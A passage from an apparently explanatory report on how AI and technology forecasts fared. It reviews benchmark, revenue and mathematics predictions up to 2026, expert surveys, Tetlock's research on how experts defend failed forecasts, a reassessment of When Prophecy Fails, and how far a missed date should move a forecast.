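| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
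| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters, and Todd: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Todd made his formal forecasts after August 2025, when he joined a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. He expected higher FrontierMath scores than most of the panel did, but AI passed the score he had predicted for the end of 2026 a year early.

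Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the new trend would last, so he often forecast results halfway between the new trend and the old one. This was a reasonable hedge, but it guaranteed a miss if either trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. With steady progress on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so scores seem to rise slowly at first and then quickly. This pattern breaks down near the top, since a score of 60% can't double. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

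Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three fell within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. The misses count less against him than separate mistakes would, because failing to foresee one general speed-up in AI would produce errors on maths, programming and revenue together.

Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and it has. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high.

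### Some forecasters were about right

One group did well, an exception to Todd's "almost everyone." Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. They were fairly junior, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

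| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
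| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd, some months later, expected for the end of 2026. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, as did AI 2027. Several had argued that companies work especially hard on that benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to improve. Epoch AI's reviewer thought these were good arguments, was puzzled that they had failed, and didn't think forecasters as a whole should change much in response.

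They also overestimated how fast public concern would grow, by a factor of about three, and greatly underestimated revenue growth. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and it then grew almost fivefold, so even a forecaster who knew the true figure and expected it to triple would have been too low, at $19 billion.

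Customers spent five times as much in a year, which broke an earlier pattern in which AI seemed to keep doing better on tests without mattering much more to anyone. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored 69 Metaculus forecasts and found no bias overall, but the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

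### Thirty years early on mathematics

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and that it classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, proved the Riemann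 hypothesis, another Millennium problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The researchers had expected to wait thirty years but waited only 21 months. Their forecast was off by a factor of about seventeen, compared with a factor of four for Simon's chess prediction. A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, but few people who give an event even odds within thirty years expect it within two.

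Mathematicians were no better prepared. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the October results was "complete science fiction". Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's success. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

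The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better, but its question was easier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The 60% forecast gets a good score of 0.16, but it would not have led readers in 2025 to start preparing for 2026.

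### How the researchers' dates moved

The December 2024 survey belongs to a series that began in 2016, when Katja Grace asked 352 leading researchers about 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their answers in early 2023 and at first found them remarkably good. Six milestones had come earlier than the median predicted date and six later. The researchers had also correctly predicted that AI would write a decent high-school history essay in 2023.

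In 2022 Grace repeated the survey with the same wording, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the new medians and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 thought this would take until 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

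Alexander's explanation is that people asked for a date they have never thought about give a number of years that sounds long enough for a hard problem, and they give roughly the same number whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone's date slipped by three years, half as far as it would have if forecasters had given the same number of years both times. He mentions Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years off. The Millennium answer, given in 2024, was 2054, exactly thirty years away.

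The researchers had already brought their dates forward more in mathematics, though, than in any other subject. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they said 2037. Their date for AI matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a hard undergraduate contest, moved from 2051 to 2027. The new dates were still too late, and the researchers were more wrong about mathematics than about any other subject.

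AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. These opinions were not very firm, since the 2016 median was 2138 when researchers were asked about automating every occupation, which should mean nearly the same thing.

The surveys are better evidence that opinion moved than of why it moved. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the earlier rounds, which makes the dates comparable but doesn't reveal people's reasons. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so few could have explained a change in their answers.

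### Did surprised forecasters shorten their long-range dates?

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies with fixed panels, which are better for this purpose. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Across the Olympiad and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

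In the same exercise, the forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. They expected machines to be removing at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the typical participant was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to their views of the long-run risks, so readers can't use the scores to decide whose view of those risks to trust.

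The second study is the monthly panel that Todd joined. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters, who had been the more surprised group in the earlier tournament, moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both changes were modest. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

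That comparison is about importance, and there is no earlier answer to compare with the panel's date for AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. That implies only a 40% chance by 2050, so their even-odds date, counting the chance of no AGI this century, is nearer 2057. Superforecasters said 2047, also assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

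The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that being surprised hadn't changed how its members forecast. They had just learned that AI's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, while Lifland and Kokotajlo were already assuming four or five months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The experts also expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon doubled every five months from that May result, it would reach eight hours in about seven months.

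### Caplan, Matthews and Cotra

Individuals are easier to follow than panels because they usually explain themselves. ChatGPT got a D on one of Bryan Caplan's exams. In January 2023, Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six such exams by 2029. That March, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan wondered whether it had seen the answers, so he gave it a new exam, and it got another A. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Like the losers of the Levy bet, he had agreed to terms that left little to argue about, and he conceded the point years before the deadline.

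The journalist Dylan Matthews made no dated prediction, but in a 2015 Vox article he criticised the effective altruism movement for worrying about a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" and names the habits that misled him. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be getting ready for it, and he had distrusted any argument that needed much imagination. Readers can see from this what he will do differently, which they can't from Yudkowsky's blanket disavowal.

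Matthews also says that he now trusts the people who worried early much more. They have earned some of that trust, but his own article mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong, and Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology came from much the same circle as the warnings about AI. (Matthews now works for the successor to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of that circle, so he isn't a detached judge.)

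Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, has published more revisions than almost anyone. Her 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect as large as the industrial revolution's, and when someone could afford it. Her median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the report was right on most points where critics challenged it, including that larger models would keep getting better, but that its date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

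Her short-range forecasts have been good, with errors in both directions. She came third out of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged her forecasts for 2025 somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

In January 2026 she made a new set of predictions, and by 5 March she had published Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), in which she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". In August she went through ten others in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given five tasks about an 80% chance of falling to AI by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten should fall by December. By 13 August four probably had:

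- An AI had finished a Pokémon game at roughly a ten-year-old's pace.
- AI could probably make a visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale.
- Several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad.
- AI had produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not a readable paper about it. She had given this only 20%.

AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for a hundred guests, and she couldn't tell whether it had managed a child's birthday party. Overall she judged that tasks were falling 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. (Two AI models helped her with the grading, and one of them was inclined to give AI more credit than she was.)

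### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's 2040

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had long argued that AI would take a while to become really useful because it can't learn on the job as a person does. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he changed his mind over three months. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

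Patel takes some of his evidence from inside the companies, citing METR's report on Anthropic and Anthropic's own figure that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. But his main argument is about mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was proving things without showing that it could ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know which of many changes makes a model better, and can use a trick that nobody understands.

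Patel kept the parts of his old view that still seemed right to him. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeats that AI is less useful because it can't learn as people do, and says it would be naive to think that current models could automate all office work. But he no longer thinks AI needs to learn that way before it can speed up AI research. He admitted the change and gave reasons. He gave no probability, so it will be hard to say how wrong he was if 2030 passes without what he predicted.

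Many others revised their dates in the same few weeks. They were partly reacting to one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, said that Patel's interview with the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave him further reason to shorten his timeline. Mowshowitz worried that some people were going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

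Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw the same results and still has a median of 2040 for full automation. He debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November, and they disagreed less than Patel had expected (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They differed mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data until it makes about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence is "not sufficient" for more. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

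Erdil does take the surprises into account. He predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots will do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best people by 2021, and in 2022 they moved that date to 2027. Epoch AI had earlier described Erdil as arguing for timelines of several decades, so a median fourteen years away may already be a revision.

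### When should an early benchmark move the date for AGI?

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected AI to pass a difficult test in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2040. AI then passes the test in 2026, in half the time she expected. Her new date for AGI depends on why she was wrong.

If AI in general is improving twice as fast as she thought, the last ten years should shrink to five, which moves AGI to 2031. If only this step was shorter than she expected and the rest will still take ten years, AGI moves to 2036. If passing the test turned out not to require the ability she thought it measured, AI still has to acquire that ability, and she might reasonably stay at 2040.

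Cotra had the third possibility in mind when she declined to raise her odds of extreme outcomes "mechanically". She had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI does best on tasks of that kind. A proof is also easier to check than a wedding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar distinction in software. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at programming jobs that take people years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the jobs needed few new ideas. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the jobs would have to be closer to hours or days long.

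The results in mathematics should still change the views of anyone who had said, as Todd did, that solving hard exercises was a long way from having new ideas, because AI overcame the obstacle he had named in advance. They should change Erdil's views less if, as Epoch AI says, he already thought benchmarks were a poor guide to AGI. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and have very different dates for AGI. In its survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected such machines later, so the 2025 scores gave little reason to prefer one group's dates.

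Sceptics can abuse this defence, but the test for an honest reinterpretation works here too. If the forecaster would have called AI being stuck at 30% on FrontierMath in late 2026 evidence that AGI was far away, then 94% has to count as evidence that it is nearer.

AI revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score, because customers pay for work they want done, and even forecasters who expected AGI soon had underestimated it. But the rapid revenue growth has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as a forecaster with a date of 2040 would have predicted. That forecaster could say now which difficult, poorly specified job would change her mind if AI did it from start to finish. Cotra's example of organizing a wedding for a hundred guests would be a reasonable choice.

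## What patterns has research found in failed predictions?

Simon and Drexler are famous, so many people have checked what happened to their predicted dates. To study how forecasters behave in general, researchers have collected large numbers of AI predictions and questioned experts whose political forecasts had failed. In 1954, a team of psychologists joined a group that was waiting for the end of the world.

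### Is AI always twenty years away?

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong, who later organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each one to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He then calculated how many years after the prediction each date fell.

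The predicted dates were 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Fifteen forecasts had failed by 2012, and their dates had been about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell expert forecasts from amateur ones or from past failures, and that anyone using such a date should treat it as far more uncertain.

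They had expected experts to do badly. Experts tend to judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI had ever received that feedback. It is also easier to predict the result of steady work than to predict when a new idea will arrive. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something that needs a new idea, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems like it will be solved.

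One cynical explanation for why predictions cluster around twenty years away is that this is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong in mid-career. Another, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

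AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* provides further evidence against the law. If the law were true, a sixty-year-old would expect a much shorter wait than a thirty-year-old. But age and predicted wait were almost uncorrelated (−0.017).

Resemblance to past failures is weaker evidence against a forecast than it seems. Nobody had built a human-level machine by 2012, so every forecast that had expired by then was bound to have failed, however good the forecaster. The same answer, "twenty years", can also be bad in 1970 and good in 2010. The median date in the original collection was 2030, which may turn out to be quite accurate given what AI could do by late 2026, even though many individual forecasts were far off.

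### How much depends on who was counted?

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that were missing, for a total of 65. It recorded the first year in which each person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not, instead of using a midpoint rule. Under a midpoint rule, someone who expects AI "within about 100 years" could seem to expect it fifty years sooner than someone who says "in about 100 years", though they probably mean much the same thing.

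The median wait was then 30 years, which is outside the cluster. Part of the change may come from the edits to the list, but the midpoint rule could also have helped to create the cluster, since it turns "within forty years" into twenty. (The review of fusion forecasts by Takeda and colleagues used midpoints as well.)

The predicted wait was about the same in forecasts made before and after 2000, but all six forecasts made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median. That would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so the early forecasters in the collection were probably more optimistic than later ones.

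Among experts' forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 people, so the 18-year gap is rough. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, which would produce a gap even if they knew no more than other researchers, but 2033 now looks like the better forecast.

Muehlhauser found a more basic problem. About 70% of the 65 forecasts come from three groups. Five are from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser lists another 29 as "other", which would make 75, so the number should probably be 19.) Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site created by the institute that commissioned the search. The searchers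 may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find, and people in the machine learning community might have found different ones.

Experts and amateurs may have given such similar dates because many of them belonged to the same circles and had probably read each other's predictions. The opinions of eighteen futurists who have spent years arguing on the same mailing lists are not independent.

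### Why lists of failures can't give a failure rate

Most collections of old predictions are less careful than this one, because their compilers wanted to amuse readers or make a point. Suppose forecasters publish 1,000 dated predictions and exactly half come true. Later writers remember one in ten of the misses and one in a hundred of the successes. Their list will contain 50 misses and 5 successes, a failure rate of 91%. Readers couldn't calculate the true rate from the list without knowing how likely the writers were to remember each kind.

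Even a complete list of missed deadlines would mislead if all the forecasts were about one event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose that in 2000 one person predicts human-level AI for 2010 and another for 2100, and it arrives in 2030. The first is wrong by 20 years and the second by 70. But from 2010 to 2030 only the first counts as a failure, and the second looks prudent. Lists of missed deadlines therefore favour people who give late dates, until the event happens and many of them turn out to be wrong at once.

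The predictions people choose to publish are a biased sample. AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. In three comparisons, the survey's median date was 7 to 23 years later, and in the other four it was about the same. People with surprising opinions may be keener to announce them, which would explain the differences. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and did not match exactly.

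A list of failed predictions is useful for studying how people explain their mistakes. But to learn how often forecasters are wrong, a researcher has to collect forecasts before their outcomes are known, then count how many fail.

### What experts say when they turn out wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock gave experts three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. Most of them had doctorates, and on average they had worked in their field for twelve years, but they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome the same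 chance.

Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far their own earlier answers implied they should. In an invented example, an expert is 80% sure of her theory of Soviet politics. She thinks the old guard has a 90% chance of staying in power if the theory is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. The old guard then falls. By her own estimates, this had a 10% chance of happening if the theory was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong, so her confidence in the theory should drop to 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), which is 40%.

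Tetlock's experts changed their beliefs less than this kind of calculation required. He divided them into "foxes", who combine many ideas and distrust grand theories, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. In the Soviet example, a typical fox would end up 56% sure of the theory and a typical hedgehog 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in their theories after being wrong.

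This is some of the best evidence that experts learn too little from failed forecasts, though stubbornness may not be the only reason. The experts were answering a long survey with nothing at stake, and Collins suspects that they gave many answers without much thought. An expert who wrote down 90% that way might reasonably decide afterwards that the number was wrong rather than the theory, but she should then admit that her first answer was careless.

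The experts Tetlock studied often defended their failed forecasts. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists three of their defences: the forecast was off only on timing, it was a close call, or the forecaster had bad luck. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Some who started out confident in their ability ended up talking as if nobody could forecast politics.

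Experts often asked for credit because their own predictions had nearly come true, but almost none suggested forgiving other people's near misses.

Many experts remembered giving higher odds to what happened than they really had. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals and conservatives both failed to foresee Gorbachev's reforms. Liberals had feared that President Reagan was pushing the Soviets back towards Stalinism, while conservatives had thought the Soviet system could not change. Afterwards virtually everyone felt they had been right in some way, and conservatives said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

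### When is "almost right" a fair defence?

These defences are sometimes true. In 1995 voters in Quebec rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. Someone who had given the other result a 60% chance could fairly call that a near miss, because the count was so close. By the same reasoning, someone who had been 95% sure of rejection should accept that they were lucky. A near-miss defence is much weaker when its only evidence is that the forecaster can imagine things going differently.

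Simon used the timing defence when he called the delay in his chess prediction coming true a small "error factor". The defence is fair against critics who doubted that the event would happen at all, but not if people relied on the date. The forecaster should also be able to name a later date by which the event must happen for the prediction to be right. Otherwise, the forecaster could use the defence indefinitely. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs said that his questions covered too short a period to show the deep trends they believed in. But those trends conflicted, so most of the hedgehogs would have to be wrong eventually.

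"The right mistake" is a good defence of a decision, but not of a forecast. A homeowner can sensibly buy flood insurance while thinking a flood unlikely, but the wish to be insured doesn't justify saying that a flood is probable. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this and other defences, hedgehogs still did worse than foxes.

Foxes were more prone than the average expert to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts to divide the question of whether Canada would break up into many such scenarios and give a probability for each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. People who readily see how events could have gone another way may admit mistakes more easily, but they can also find too many scenarios plausible. The hedgehogs' average forecast, meanwhile, beat 95% of individual hedgehogs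 because their extreme errors partly cancelled out.

### Did the flying-saucer believers double down?

The best-known account of how a group responds to a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

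No saucers came, and early on 21 December Martin announced a new message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists, believers who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers, kept their faith and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to reduce the conflict. On this theory, persuading other people would make the believers feel less foolish.

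Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers and from UFO magazines of the time that this account is largely false. The group had been looking for converts for months. In May 1954 Martin reported a message telling her to "spread the news". In August her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none printed his announcement, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

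The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and another believer spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. The psychologists treated the salesman's visit as part of the quiet period and the sergeant's as an example of vigorous recruiting.

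The observers also influenced the group, and one of them, the psychologist Riecken, contributed to its most famous reinterpretation, the message that the flood had been called off. Martin called Riecken "the favorite son of the Most God", and he let the believers think he had a special spiritual role. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed and told him, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his faith had returned, and only then did Martin write the message.

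The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly calls Martin's statement recanting, but this report counts both statements as reinterpretation because neither Martin nor Laughead admitted a mistake. Martin later abandoned the prediction. She went on teaching for decades under another name, and none of the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers compiled defends or describes the 1954 prophecy.

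Other studies found little sign of a rush for converts. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 didn't start recruiting after its apocalypse failed to arrive, a Baha'i sect lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses preached less after failed dates. Scholars of religion have still often said that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. In another paper, Kelly checked five examples of survival from an influential review and found that two of the groups had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Groups that survive are easier to study than groups that vanish, so this literature is biased toward survival, the opposite of the bias in a list of failed forecasts.

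Not everyone accepts all of this. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, quoted in SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), Kelly's paper exposes many ethical breaches, but some people don't think it completely overturns the older work. A commenter in the forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* thought Kelly was somewhat overselling the difference between Festinger's account and what happened, but admitted to having read neither the book nor the archive.

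Kelly's case is strongest on the recruiting before December, because the psychologists' own notes contradict their book. It is weaker on how quickly members stopped believing, because police were threatening Martin's household and a court was questioning Laughead's sanity, which could have scattered even firm believers. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, so he relies on their later silence about the prophecy. He has put redacted copies of the documents online, where other historians can check them.

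The evidence supports only a fairly modest version of the 1956 claim. Some believers defended the prophecy for a few days, and a few stayed interested for weeks. Martin and the Laugheads stopped believing in the flood prediction but kept believing in aliens and psychic messages. The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one group, since psychologists have also tested it in laboratory experiments. But the case no longer supports the idea that a failed prediction normally makes a community more committed.

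### Are technology forecasters like a doomsday group?

People who call AI or nanotechnology enthusiasts a cult often have this story in mind, and there are some similarities. Forecasters can build careers and friendships around an expected event, and the futurists of the 1990s were a small community whose members knew each other well. Such people may find it hard to admit that a date was wrong, especially if their friends would have to admit it too.

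But technology forecasters differ from Martin's group more than they resemble it. Anyone could check on 21 December 1954 whether a flood had covered North America, and no later flood could have made Martin right. A fusion plant that misses its date can still open ten years later, and engineers can measure progress in the meantime. The forum commenter similarly distinguished a prophecy that anyone can check from a claim that takes a lot of research to test, but was comparing Martin's followers with the psychologists who wrote about them. Technology forecasters also have outside funders and critics, and most have given up less than Laughead, who lost his job.

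Carrying on after a missed date also doesn't show that a community is deluded, because people would carry on whether they were right about a technology but too early or wrong about it altogether. An outsider has to look at the technology to tell which is the case. The better parallel is with what Martin did later, when she stopped mentioning the date but kept the larger belief. Most AI researchers did much the same after 1973, though their larger belief was much better supported.

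## How far should a missed date move a forecast?

Tetlock's hedgehogs made only about a fifth of the change that their own earlier answers called for. How far a forecaster should move after missing a date also depends on her earlier answers, in this case how likely she thought at the start that the technology would arrive in each year. She should remove the probability she gave to the years that have passed and scale up the rest so that it adds to 100% again.

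The engineer who spread her expectations over the 2030s gave her machine a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2033. If that year ends without a machine, 76 percentage points of her original forecast remain. Her 8% for 2034 becomes 8 ÷ 76, or 10.5%. She had given 26 points to the years from 2034 to 2039, so the chance of a machine by the end of 2039 falls from 50% to 26 ÷ 76, or about 34%. Her median therefore moves past 2039, although she has learned only that three years went by without a machine. If she still gives 2039 as her median, she must have seen other evidence that favors an earlier arrival, and she should be able to say what it was.

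### Three forecasts with the same median

How far the median moves depends on the shape of the original forecast. Suppose three people at the start of 2000 each give a technology a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years.

- Ann is sure it will arrive within 40 years and thinks every year equally likely.
- Ben thinks it has the same chance of arriving each year, about 3.4%, however long people have already waited.
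- Cleo doesn't know how hard the problem is. She puts the chance of still waiting after t years at 1 ÷ (1 + t/20), which is one half after 20 years.

If the technology keeps failing to arrive, and they learn nothing else, their median dates move like this:

| Start of year, still no arrival | Ann's median | Ben's median | Cleo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2010 | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 |
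| 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2030 | 2035 | 2050 | 2080 |

In 2020 Ann has 20 equally likely years left, so her median is 10 years away. Ben learns nothing from waiting, so his median is still 20 years away. Cleo had given a 50% chance that the technology would not have arrived by 2020. Her new median is the date when her formula puts that chance at half as much, or 25%. This happens after 60 years, in 2060, so her median is now 40 years away.

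The difference lies in the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet. Ann's yearly rate doubles over the 20 years, from 2.5% to 5%, as it would for someone working through a list of known length. Ben's stays at 3.4%. Cleo's falls from 4.8% to 2.4%, because she began unsure whether the problem was easy or hard, and each year of failure is evidence that it is hard.

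All three keep moving their dates later without making a mistake, so a receding date is not in itself irrational. Someone like Ben or Cleo could have made the official fusion forecasts, whose dates slipped for decades.

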